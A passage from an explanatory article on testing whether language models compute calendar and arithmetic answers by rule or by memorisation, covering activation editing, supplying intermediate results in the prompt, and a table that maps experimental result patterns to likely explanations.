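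Answering the same question inside a model requires editing its activations. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions, including some that Llama had answered wrongly, into ordinary sums. For 63% of the wrongly answered questions, the model still gave the correct total, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". It had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. *World Modeling in Transformers* likewise traced the taxi network's illegal turns to a weak position signal, although the network's map was good.

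Researchers without access to activations can supply intermediate results in the prompt, one at a time. In Han and Liu's hardest task, models had to compare the name of a day with four names in a person's birth chart. Qwen3-32B, answering immediately, scored 0% when the prompt described every name and 1% when it listed every relation between them. It scored about 90% when the prompt listed only the relations in question. So the model could read an answer but couldn't pick it out of a longer list. For weekdays, one could supply the weekday of 1 January, and then whether the year is a leap year. Researchers should check that the model uses these results. On one of Han and Liu's tasks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 98% to 67% when it could reason first, because it recalculated facts that were already in the prompt.

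If supplying one part repairs the answer, the remaining parts work. This doesn't show whether the faulty part was missing or only unreliable.

### Matching results to a position

| Pattern of results | Likeliest position | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy follows the number of mentions and is near chance elsewhere; edits change single answers | Look-up table | A rule that fails on unfamiliar tokens |
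| Right in one region and wrong by a constant amount in the next; edits move whole groups | Partial rule | A full rule with one wrong constant |
| The same, but famous cases in the second region are right | Partial rule with stored exceptions | The famous cases are easier to read |
| Right in every region, however rare the input; edits have the predicted effects on unseen cases | Full rule, within the range tested | Many heuristics that together cover the range |
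| Immediate answers follow the number of mentions; written reasoning is right everywhere | Storage for immediate answers, a rule for written ones | A rule with too many steps for one pass |
| The probe passes its controls, but erasing and editing change nothing | Undecided | An unused by-product, an edit in the wrong layer, or further copies of the information |
| Edits work in the middle layers, but answers to hard inputs are wrong | World model with a fault in another part | A map that is accurate only for familiar inputs |
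| The probe fails, but answers stay right in held-out regions and under altered rules | Rule in an unknown form | Wrong labels for the probe, or a table larger than expected |

A conclusion holds only for the task, model and training data it was drawn from. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 92% of questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" when the interval is at most a week, but Feucht and colleagues found that it can't do the same arithmetic when asked for a sum modulo 7. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 2% on sexagenary days, while the newer and smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 86%. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths lacked the map that networks trained on random walks through the same streets had learned.
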